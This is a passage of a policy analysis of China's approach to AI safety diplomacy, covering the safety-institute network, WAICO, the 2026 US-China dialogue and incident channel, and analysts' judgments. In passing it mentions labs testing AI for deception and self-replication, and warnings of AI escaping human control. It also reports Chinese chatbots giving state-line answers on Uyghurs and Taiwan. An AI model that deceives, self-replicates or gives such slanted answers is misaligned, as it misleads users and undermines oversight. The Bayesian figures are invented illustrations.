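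Asia Society observed that when Chinese researchers ask for access to the systems whose safety they are supposed to assess, a normal request from an evaluator, people in Washington can easily take it as an attempt to obtain sensitive technology. The close ties between American laboratories and their government also encourage Beijing to see those laboratories as part of the American security state. Either side could reasonably worry that an offer of joint testing is an intelligence operation.

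A further problem is practical: CnAISDA does not test models itself, so American testers would have to work out which Chinese institution could speak for China and which could run an experiment. These may not be the same institution.

### Should the network admit China?

The case for admitting China is that dangerous AI could harm people far from where it was built, so a network working toward common safety standards will have a large gap in its coverage if it leaves out one of the two leading AI powers. Adan and colleagues made this point in 2024, and added that wider membership would give the network more legitimacy and might reveal problems that current members overlook.

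RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which is about American policy in general rather than the network, uses Cold War history to argue for early contact. The United States shared permissive action links, a technology for controlling nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union because an accidental or rogue Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Earlier contact between the two countries' experts helped make this possible. The lack of comparable contact with China and Pakistan hindered sharing with them, even though circumstances tended to favour it. If AI is similar, governments that wait for a crisis before meeting their Chinese counterparts may be too late.

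The same RAND commentary contains the best case against technical cooperation, which is that much safety work also makes AI more capable. A method that trains models to follow human preferences can instil the Chinese Communist Party's values as easily as liberal ones. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to carry them out. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially valuable to Chinese developers short of advanced chips. Even work that only improved safety might backfire if it made the Chinese military confident enough to use AI that was still unreliable. American officials similarly feared that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them.

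One reply is that China's researchers are good enough to discover most of these techniques themselves. RAND partly accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. That argument is fair for secrets worth keeping, but much weaker for the work the network has published. The network's first joint exercise tested a freely available model on academic knowledge and languages, and its guide for evaluators is open to all. A Chinese participant would have learned little from either that could help build a weapon or a better model.

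The members' private discussions may be more sensitive, but the network already faces that problem. Adan and colleagues advised against sharing companies' unreleased models across the whole network, even without China in it, and thought it might be best to share methods for testing national security risks only among countries that already share intelligence. Canada's institute has since argued that evaluators should withhold sensitive details about weapons and cyberattacks while being as open as possible about everything else. China could join on the same terms as members such as Kenya and France, which might not see everything that Britain and the United States see.

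Adan and colleagues proposed to formalise such differences through tiers of membership.

| Tier | Meant for | Rights | Possible Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or equivalent | Votes, leadership of working groups, all shared resources | None proposed |
| Associate | Countries with newer efforts, or ones that core members hesitate to work with closely | Working groups and some resources, but no vote | The Chinese government |
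| Observer | Other bodies and people with relevant expertise | Particular projects and expert advice | Individual scientists, Tsinghua's governance institute, the Shanghai laboratory, CAICT |

One plan would give China a seat in the network without a vote, with Bletchley's mix of open and closed sessions as a precedent. This answers many of the security objections, but Beijing might not accept it. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative criticizes "exclusive groups", and a seat without a vote, in a body where Kenya has a vote, could embarrass Chinese officials more than having no seat. Sending scientists as observers would be easier for both sides, since neither government would have to defend the arrangement as a matter of status.

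RAND's preferred solution, keeping to non-technical subjects, suits the network less well than it did in 2024. RAND suggested discussing risk management, red lines, AI incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. It thought Americans might even learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's main AI regulations at the time required in some form. But the network has since narrowed its work to measurement and evaluation, which is technical almost by definition, so most of the subjects RAND suggested now belong in a government dialogue or at a summit.

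Another objection, about the network's size, would apply to any new member, whatever its intentions. CSIS warned that each addition could weaken the consensus and speed of a small group, so it wanted applicants to prove that they could contribute. China would pass a test of technical ability more easily than some founding members, but it would do worse on consensus. CSIS also valued the network as a way to extend American leadership in AI governance, and Beijing would hardly join to support that goal.

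Full membership is therefore unlikely while Washington holds its present view, and the case for it is weaker than the case for limited joint work. A Chinese laboratory could take part in a repeat of the first exercise, testing the same published model on the same harmless subjects, though nobody is known to have offered this. Such a test would put few secrets at risk. China would have to provide staff time and comparable results instead of a signature, so a refusal would be real evidence for the presence reading.

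## China's own organisation and its talks with Washington, 2026

The hosts of the summits and the members of the institute network decided which meetings China could join. In 2026 Beijing also worked through an organisation of its own in Shanghai and direct talks with the United States, and it had far more say in both. Xi Jinping appeared in person for both, but never at a summit in the series.

### The founding of WAICO

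At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. People's Daily's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and named Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the other founders. China Economic Review also listed Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon.

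None of these countries belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Neither outlet named a Western founder, and Chinese state media would very likely have mentioned one if there had been any. Only three of the ten named founders (China, Brazil and Indonesia) had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

China is the only one of the ten with a leading frontier developer, so a WAICO rule on frontier models would mostly affect Chinese companies. This is one reason not to expect such a rule soon.

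### Safety in the agreement and in Xi's speech

The founding agreement commits WAICO to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to People's Daily. In the Global Times article *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, Ma and Zhang (2026) added that the organisation will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and take a "people-centered approach". The passages these articles quote list safety as one aim among several and attach no task to it, such as testing models, setting risk thresholds or reporting accidents.

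Xi gave the keynote at WAIC the next day. He called for openness, awareness of risk, respect between civilisations and better global governance. On risk, he said that AI must always remain under human control. He also called for measures to forestall "loss of control". Max Tegmark, who was in the audience, reportedly told an acquaintance that he could have written the safety portion himself, according to ChinaTechNews' *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a magazine essay that the site republished.

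In the same part of the speech, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI, which the essay interpreted as criticism of American export controls. On that reading, his remarks on anquan covered a trade dispute as well as the risk of AI escaping human control.

Xi was much more specific about access to AI than about safety. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. China will also set up centres for applying AI with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the League of Arab States, and help 30 countries use Mazu, its AI-based weather warning system. On safety, China Economic Review reported only a general promise to improve laws, standards and ethical guidelines, with no date or budget.

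### Why did China want its own organisation?

Many Western observers see WAICO as an attempt to set the rules for AI. China Economic Review called it part of an effort to shape technology governance outside the UN system. An unnamed American scholar of AI policy told the essay's writer in Shanghai that "we've completely ceded the AI-governance agenda to China". The essay put much of the blame on Washington, arguing that its retreat from international cooperation gave China time to present itself as the more cautious power.

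Xi asked for closer alignment of "governance rules and technical standards", so the reading has some basis. But nothing quoted from the agreement gives WAICO the power to make binding rules, and its members cannot set standards for countries that stay out. Members could influence one another's choice of technology, though this may matter more commercially than for safety. "Outside the UN system" is also a little harsh, since Secretary-General António Guterres attended and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative.

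A friendlier reading is that China is providing a service to poorer countries. Luigi Gambardella, who heads ChinaEU, a digital association in Brussels, told the Global Times that China's openness could help ensure that all humanity shares in the benefits of AI. His organisation's business is links with China, so the weather system, Mazu, is better evidence than his opinion. Ma and Zhang reported that agencies in more than 40 countries had used it through cloud platforms in the previous year. The training offer is modest by comparison, at 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of about 130 developing countries.

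Aid can also bring China influence, since a ministry that learns to forecast storms on a Chinese system gets both a useful service and a reason to buy more Chinese technology.

WAICO might also be a response to exclusion. Li proposed it eight months after the international network held its first meeting without China, and Xi's complaint about national security fits that explanation. But exclusion did not create the ambition, though it probably made the project more attractive to Beijing, because Xi had already called for talks on an international AI institution in October 2023, before Bletchley and the network's creation.

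None of these motives has much to do with catastrophic risk. China proposed WAICO and hosts it, and with that much influence it put access and development first. That choice is harder to attribute to others than China's position at the summits, where one could argue that a host had removed the safety language and China had merely gone along. Some of the emphasis may still reflect what the other 28 founders wanted, since a government without an AI industry has more use for training than for rules about frontier models.

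### Does WAICO replace the summits?

So far WAICO looks like a supplement to the summits. China kept a low profile in New Delhi five months before the organisation existed, and no summit in the series has taken place since. WAICO also cannot bring Chinese and American ministers together on a stage, as the Bletchley summit did. If Beijing wants to influence how American companies develop AI, it has to deal with Washington outside WAICO.

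### The September agreement

The two governments had tried such talks before, in Geneva in 2024. Biden administration officials came prepared to discuss frontier risks, but according to the ChinaTechNews essay, the Chinese side steered the conversation to export controls and the talks ended without progress. The two countries later agreed only that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

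The next attempt began inside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two trade teams had held "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges". At these talks, in New York on 20 September 2026, Vice Premier He Lifeng spent eight hours with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, according to Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026; roughly, "what did China and the US actually discuss on AI?"), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

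Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. After the three-day visit, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling incidents. The White House published the American version in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both that version and the Chinese State Council's statement.

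| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |

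The American and Chinese texts match closely except in what they call the technology. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. But the Chinese statement still called it AI. This difference is harmless in itself, but a similar disagreement about what counts as an incident would be more serious.

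Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what a warning would contain. Wang thought the channel was still only a concept, and that the hardest question was who would decide whether an incident was a serious threat to national security. Beijing would not want Washington to decide that alone.

Wang also saw a possible motive in a CNN report published two days before the New York talks. According to Wang's summary, an American military analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East that spring. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. Neither government has linked this episode to the agreement. The negotiators had probably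 been working on the idea of a channel before the story broke, since they were able to discuss it two days later, but the episode shows why both governments might want one.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the visit, though some experts told the outlet that working groups could stop problems from escalating. Beijing was more positive, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

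China's conduct before the agreement is better evidence than its praise afterwards. Greer had kept chip controls off the agenda, according to Wang, and on 8 September American agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models. Beijing went ahead with the talks anyway. In 2024 it had used a meeting about AI risk to argue about chips, so this is a real change and modestly supports the engagement reading. But China was also negotiating tariff cuts that month, which gave it good reason to avoid a dispute.

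### Did the November round take place?

People involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state media, that time had been short in September and that the two governments planned to take up specific problems in November. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "what the November AI talks will cover") suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen to a government that failed to report one. The post does not commit either government, but its list is far more demanding than any summit declaration China has signed.

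By November 2026, the American position had moved at least as far as the Chinese one. On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At Bletchley three years earlier, Britain had not invited China to the meeting where the United States and other governments agreed their statement on safety testing. In April 2026 Bessent had attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for inviting foreigners, including Chinese researchers, to tell Americans how to regulate AI.

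It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Xinhua mentioned neither a round of the dialogue nor the incident channel in its account of the meeting. On 24 November Gilad Abiri, in an opinion article for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met without publicity or counted the leaders' conversation as the round.

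The leaders' accounts contain little of what Yuyuan Tantian had hoped for. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

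The AI talks grew out of trade negotiations, so they may depend on them. The trade truce between the two countries was due to expire in January 2027, although BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain it. Washington tightened its limits on advanced chips for China three days before the leaders met, but the meeting went ahead.

### Xi asks for human control, Trump resists rules

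Xi sounded more cautious than Trump in both September and November. At the White House, he called for the two countries to prevent AI misuse together and to keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump had written that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's anquan risks. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. According to BigGo Finance, he added that he would not allow strong rules meant to suppress the technology.

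The practical difference is smaller than the contrast in tone. Xinhua's accounts of the two meetings contain no Chinese proposal to limit what developers may build or release, so Trump's description of China's position may have been roughly right about regulation. Xi also risks little by calling for human control while Trump is president, because nobody will ask Beijing to accept strict rules as long as Washington refuses them.

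Abiri wanted the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Abiri thought the main obstacle was an idea that had become American policy, but such talks would be hard for China too, because it also has no binding pre-release rules for catastrophic risks.

### Why a working channel would count for more than a signature

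Agreeing to set up a channel demands about as little of China as signing a declaration, but using the channel would demand more. If China warned the United States about a dangerous failure in a Chinese model, it would be admitting the failure, revealing something about what the model can do, and perhaps giving Washington a reason for new restrictions. It would face these consequences again with each warning, which makes them what CSET calls instalment costs, and an insincere government has good reason to avoid them. The United States could also check the warning against what it saw happening, whereas most of the Bletchley Declaration is too vague to check.

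Suppose that a serious incident involving a Chinese model becomes known to American officials from other evidence. As before, the numbers are invented. A sincere government would have reported it with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.1. If China did report it, an observer who started from even odds would raise the probability of sincerity to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%.

In the earlier example, a signature raised it only to 53%. If China had stayed silent about the incident, the probability would fall to

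0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 31%.

Silence is much harder to interpret when nobody knows whether anything has happened. If the chance of a reportable incident in a given year is 0.3, a sincere government stays silent all year with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82, and an insincere one with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.97. A quiet year then lowers the estimate only to

0.82 / (0.82 + 0.97) ≈ 46%.

An unused channel would therefore show little, at least for the first few years. Both governments would learn more from the steps that come before any alert, such as naming the officials who answer, agreeing on deadlines and running a drill. Each step takes work, though it demands less of a government than issuing a real warning.

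A country makes this sacrifice only when it warns about its own models. Beijing would lose nothing by warning about an American one. Bessent's description fits the test because, according to EconoTimes, he wants each side to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models.

The cargo ship affair shows how hard this could be for Washington too. The Americans made a mistake involving a Chinese ship, and the Pentagon declined to comment even after CNN reported it. Warnings would probably also be confidential, so American officials might have good evidence about China's sincerity that outside analysts never see.

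### Geneva and the Manchester Compact

China will probably attend the Geneva summit in June 2027, since it has attended every previous summit in the series. How it will act there is harder to predict if Switzerland brings back the subjects that Paris and New Delhi dropped.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has meanwhile called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement his office published on 30 November 2026. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

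China belongs to the G20, so Britain does not have to decide whether to invite it, a decision Sunak faced before Bletchley. If the compact goes to the whole group and China does not join, observers will not be able to attribute its absence to exclusion.

It is too early to say whether China will join, because the content is not yet settled. Xi could accept the part on human control in words he already uses. Disclosure and independent checks would be harder to accept, since China's government did not sign in Seoul when ministers endorsed outside evaluation of frontier models. Beijing may never have to choose, because the G20 normally works by consensus and Trump could block a demanding text first.

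## How analysts judge the record as a whole

Most Western analysts treat China's summit diplomacy as one sign among many of whether Beijing takes the dangers of AI seriously. They also look at research papers, party documents, censorship rules and even the handling of Covid-19, and much of their disagreement comes from which of these they choose to consider.

### The case for optimism

As of April 2026, MIRI listed eleven promising signals as evidence of a Chinese "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". The list's main strength is that the warnings come from several parts of the state and go back years. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in July 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Britain had not yet decided whether to invite China to Bletchley, so Zhang was not saying this to get an invitation or in return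 for one. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that everyone ignores.

MIRI campaigns for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Such an agreement would be hopeless without China, so MIRI has a reason to look for good news. Its list leaves out unpromising signals, such as China declining to endorse a declaration on military AI in 2024.

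Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, relied more on scientific work and found "mounting evidence" that China shares the concern about catastrophic risk. One of his examples is Gao Wen, the director of a major laboratory, who co-wrote a 2021 paper warning that if AI improved itself until it far surpassed people, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. Gao sits on government advisory bodies and was then the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. Research groups at top universities were also publishing technical work on keeping advanced systems under control, though the leading companies published little. Sheehan was more cautious about the state, whose plans were still unclear.

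The nuclear statement that Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 is a different kind of evidence, because Beijing may have made a diplomatic sacrifice to accept it. According to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, a first-hand American account, the two governments needed more than a year to agree on it. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China distanced itself somewhat from a close partner by accepting it. None of the summit declarations required a comparable sacrifice. However, the statement covers only nuclear weapons, and a government could want humans in charge of those without worrying about frontier AI in general.

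The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which trains diplomats and hosts talks between governments, has published the broadest claim. Its paper *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* argues that the major powers are "beginning to agree" on catastrophic risks, citing China's published framework on frontier risks, laws in Brazil and South Korea, and guidance from the EU and India. These documents show that many governments now list similar dangers, but not that they agree on what to do, which was the difficulty in Seoul.

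### Sincere scholars and a half-committed state

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment has moved from the optimistic view towards a middle one. In October 2024 Singer wrote of a "surprising convergence" between Chinese and Western understanding of frontier risks, and saw growing evidence that the party leadership was considering how to tackle them. In the June 2025 CnAISDA study, Singer and two colleagues distinguished sincere experts from a state that mainly wanted a part in global discussions. In October 2025 the three concluded in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA and the wider Chinese field had so far taken "little substantive action" against risks of global scale.

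Singer's question changed more than his facts did. In 2024 he asked whether China's leaders knew about the danger, and a party document calling for AI oversight was reasonable evidence that they did. A year later he asked what they had done, and the call for oversight had produced a platform for talking to foreigners. Still, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he acknowledged in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) that earlier dialogues had failed but thought that diplomacy could work this time.

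One explanation for the state's partial commitment is that its priorities move in cycles. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that since 2017 the leadership has been pulled between control and growth, and that the balance shifts with its view of China's economy and technological position. If they are right, a year with little activity on safety may reflect a weak economy as much as a lack of concern, and any judgment of Beijing's attitude will go out of date.

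Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. In his account, they expect American laboratories to solve the hard problems of alignment and security, and think they can "piggyback on that work". A company that reasons this way might believe in the risks and still spend very little on reducing them.

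Sheehan has changed his approach too. He told Thompson that Americans fit every new development into a story about approaching human-level AI, whereas China's political leaders have not been drawn to that conclusion. In July 2026, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposed a policy that would not depend on anyone's sincerity. Each country would make its own AI safer out of self-interest, and the two would exchange testing methods and warnings where that helped. Sheehan argues that Americans should not take Chinese officials' word that they are testing for a risk, but he thinks a detailed conversation usually reveals whether they have thought about it seriously. If the officials want only to trade safety promises for chips, he believes Washington should walk away.

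The Chinese delegation did badly by that test in Geneva in 2024, when it steered a meeting about frontier risks towards export controls. The talks that began in September 2026 will be a better test, because their agenda excluded chips from the start.

Sheehan and Singer run Carnegie's China AI Initiative together, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Singer also convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts. These give him access to people most critics know only from documents, but also a professional interest in the dialogues being worthwhile.

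### A poor safety record

Bill Drexel, of the Washington think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), has doubted China's commitment since before Bletchley. In the summer of 2023, in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Joe Webster asked him and his colleague Hannah Kelley why they thought AI accidents were most likely in China. They pointed to the scientist He Jiankui's gene-edited babies and the mishandling of Covid-19. Officials had harassed or detained people who raised the alarm about Covid, about SARS in 2002 and about HIV-contaminated blood in the 1990s. Kelley thought the censorship that followed each disaster kept the public from learning from it. She also questioned whether China's support for international standards was "all for show."

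Drexel was somewhat more open that November. He told Henshall and Gordon that it was "very interesting" to see Chinese scholars sign a warning about AI at the time of the summit, and he suspected that they had cleared it with officials. His April 2025 CNAS report, *Promethean Rivalry*, is much harder on Beijing. It calls China's "deficient safety culture" probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk from AI, and argues that the United States would do more good by outcompeting China than by seeking limited agreements with it. It also makes a diplomatic argument that most optimists overlook: many developing countries suspect that safety rules would hold them back, so each American warning about extinction helps China present itself as the friendlier power.

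Even so, Drexel rated the chances of cooperation on catastrophic risks "medium-low", higher than for the report's other three subjects. He advised continuing to work discreetly on AI safety norms. In May 2026 his think tank, CNAS, urged Trump to seek measures with Xi to prevent accidents with military AI (CNAS 2026).

Drexel and Kelley's evidence concerns competence and openness more than motive. Leaders could be terrified of runaway AI and still preside over a system that punishes engineers for reporting it. The record on Covid is most relevant to the new incident channel with Washington, since Beijing cannot pass on news of an accident that a laboratory has hidden from it. Their doubt about the influence of China's safety advocates is less convincing now. In 2023 Drexel called such writers "somewhat peripheral", but some of them now speak for China abroad with the government's support.

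### Influence, delay and cheating

The harshest verdict comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that works mainly on nuclear deterrence. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing would want international limits on AI because it intends to cheat, knowing that American companies will obey the law, and because it is behind in models and chips and so gains if everyone else slows down. As evidence, they cite China's conduct under trade agreements and German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. They also note that Anthropic caught Chinese state-sponsored hackers using its Claude model against about thirty targets, and disclosed this a few months after Premier Li proposed WAICO.

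The argument that AI agreements are hard to verify is strong. Inspectors can count missiles, but an AI model looks the same whether it is drafting a legal brief or a phishing campaign. This would make a binding treaty hard to enforce, even between friendly governments. It matters little for the summits, because their declarations set no limits that a government could break.

The claim that China wants to slow American AI development is easier to check. In June and July 2026, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require slowing development. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that these statements prompted no official response in China. In September, Dario Amodei combined the idea with a call for tighter chip controls, and China's foreign ministry dismissed his essay as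 "fearmongering". A government trying to delay American companies could have endorsed the earlier proposals. Beijing may have stayed silent because its endorsement would have ended support for the idea in Washington, but the silence still counts somewhat against the claim.

Dodge and Hochberg also describe WAICO as a rival to the British and American safety institutes in which Beijing would set the rules. Beijing could plausibly set the rules, but calling WAICO a rival to those institutes confuses it with CnAISDA, since no published account of WAICO includes testing models. According to a note at the end, Claude wrote most of the section containing this passage, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

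The closest parallel to this critique in Congress concerns products. The Republican chairmen behind a November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) call the free release of Chinese models a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and compare it to the spread of Huawei's network equipment. If they are right, the praise for open-source AI in China's summit speeches is partly salesmanship. But the report also finds that American firms choose these models for their price, flexibility and performance, which would attract customers whatever Beijing intended.

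British critics judged China before the first AI safety summit had taken place. Truss predicted in 2023 that China would not keep its word, and with no summit record to draw on, she based this on how Beijing used AI at home.

### Censorship under the name of safety

Alex Colville of the China Media Project has become more sceptical of China's approach to AI safety. Introducing an interview with Sheehan in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Colville (2024) wrote that Chinese attitudes "may be at a turning point". Ten months later he listed Sheehan and Singer, with Anthropic's Jack Clark, among those who see what he called an "imagined convergence". His main evidence was the standards that rank political risks first, which China's internet regulator had issued in the meantime.

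He also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and replied that the government was protecting the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but also praised the government's work. When asked about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that no such process existed.

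A handful of questions is a small test, but the result is hardly in doubt. Sheehan and Singer have also both written about Chinese censorship. Colville's more useful point is that a Chinese company promising to "red-team" its models may have questions like these in mind. The promise alone does not show whether the company will also test for help with bioweapons. Two scientists who contributed to the standards had co-written a paper on AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Colville takes this as a sign that the standards reflect how China understands safety, but it could equally mean that the same people work on both problems.

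### Self-interest as a reason to talk

Some American politicians want talks with China even though they don't think well of it. A week before Xi's visit to the White House, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) announced a joint appeal for diplomacy. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, argued in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans do. Semafor reported in May that politicians do not divide neatly by party over talks, and that even supporters are wary of trusting Beijing.

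Walkinshaw's argument is attractive because it avoids the question of sincerity. But it proves less about conduct, because two countries can both fear an accident while each hopes the other will do what is needed to prevent it.

### Does low spending show insincerity?

Sceptics can point out that China's counterpart to an AI safety institute has no known budget. Other countries have spent little too, and Kenya and Australia joined the international network without an institute. How much this excuses China depends on which countries one compares it with.

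Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose that 60% of all governments sincerely worried about AI would leave such a body without its own budget, and 90% of insincere ones. An observer who starts at even odds and learns that China has done so lowers the probability of sincerity only to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 40%.

But a country whose companies build some of the most capable models has more reason to pay for testing than Kenya has. If only 20% of sincere governments in that position would leave the body unfunded, the figure drops to

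0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18%.

The second comparison is fairer to the sceptics, since China belongs with the United States and Britain, but it requires counting all of China's spending. The Shanghai laboratory employs people who test for deception and self-replication, and their salaries are not in any CnAISDA budget. Low spending on the coalition is therefore fair evidence that Beijing gives its representation abroad few dedicated resources, but weaker evidence that it spends little on safety work as a whole.

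### Would Washington pass the same test?

Chinese experts often accuse the United States of a double standard. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports their argument that a government truly worried about frontier AI would first regulate its own companies. Some also say Washington tends to propose guardrails when its lead is small and turn to pressure when it is large. Dodge and Hochberg similarly suspect that China wants rules because it is behind.

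The suspicion has some basis on both sides. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has written that talks should aim for safety agreements that constrain China's AI development while placing "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes this to disagree with it. European observers have also noticed the American rhetoric. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026), who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, objected to Trump's statement that America's goal "must be to dominate the future".

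| Complaint about China | The United States by the same measure |
|---|---|
| It signs texts that cost nothing | It endorsed the New Delhi text while rejecting global governance of AI |
| It puts growth before safety | Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety |
| It uses safety talks for advantage | A former official wants such talks to constrain China's AI |
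| It lacks binding national rules on catastrophic risk | It relies on state laws such as California's and on cooperation between companies and the federal government |

Critics who treat any one of these complaints as proof that China is insincere would have to say the same about the US government. Singer and colleagues partly avoid this inconsistency by recognising that other governments also have limited motivation to act.

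The objection does not work against every critic. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go as fast as possible, so American indifference to safety agreements does not weaken their argument. They object that China would break rules that America would keep. Sceptics can also reply that the charge of insincerity applies only to Beijing, which says it wants global rules, while the Trump administration openly rejects them. Washington has also set up a working institute that tests models, which China has not. The comparison weakens several arguments against China but is not evidence in its favour.

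### Do optimists mistake scholars for the state?

MIRI's list is open to this criticism because a reader who skims it could easily mistake Zeng Yi's opinions for Beijing's. Seven of its eleven entries concern officials, party documents or a declaration that China signed, and the other four concern scholars or their coalition. The officials talk about keeping control of AI, while the explicit warnings of human extinction come from Zeng.

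Scholars' opinions still have some value as evidence about policy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* borrows Sheehan's phrase "world of ideas" for the experts whose arguments inspire and frame Chinese policy before officials write it. In one example from Sheehan's 2024 article, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated almost word for word the call for human control that Xue Lan's advisory committee had made two years earlier. But experts with access to the leadership are not always alarmed about AI. Gao Wen, who had briefed the Politburo, described human-level AI as a distant possibility at a July 2024 conference where Andrew Yao called for an urgent shift towards safety research.

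The opposite mistake is to treat the views of the state's spokespeople as those of the whole country. After the foreign ministry attacked Amodei's essay, some observers concluded that China had rejected cooperation on safety altogether. Sheehan and Zhuang instead found scepticism among Chinese technologists and policy experts, much of it about Amodei's motives or whether a slowdown was feasible. Some influential policy experts privately told the pair that they were interested in slowing development. Even the government did not act as the ministry's language suggested, since Beijing still went ahead that month with the AI dialogue that China and the United States had agreed to set up after Trump's visit in May.

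In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. It is much harder to dismiss than a professor's speech at a foreign conference. But some readers may mistake the essay for the journal's own view, and it does not call for slowing down. A regulation that cited the same danger would show that the leadership is worried enough to act.
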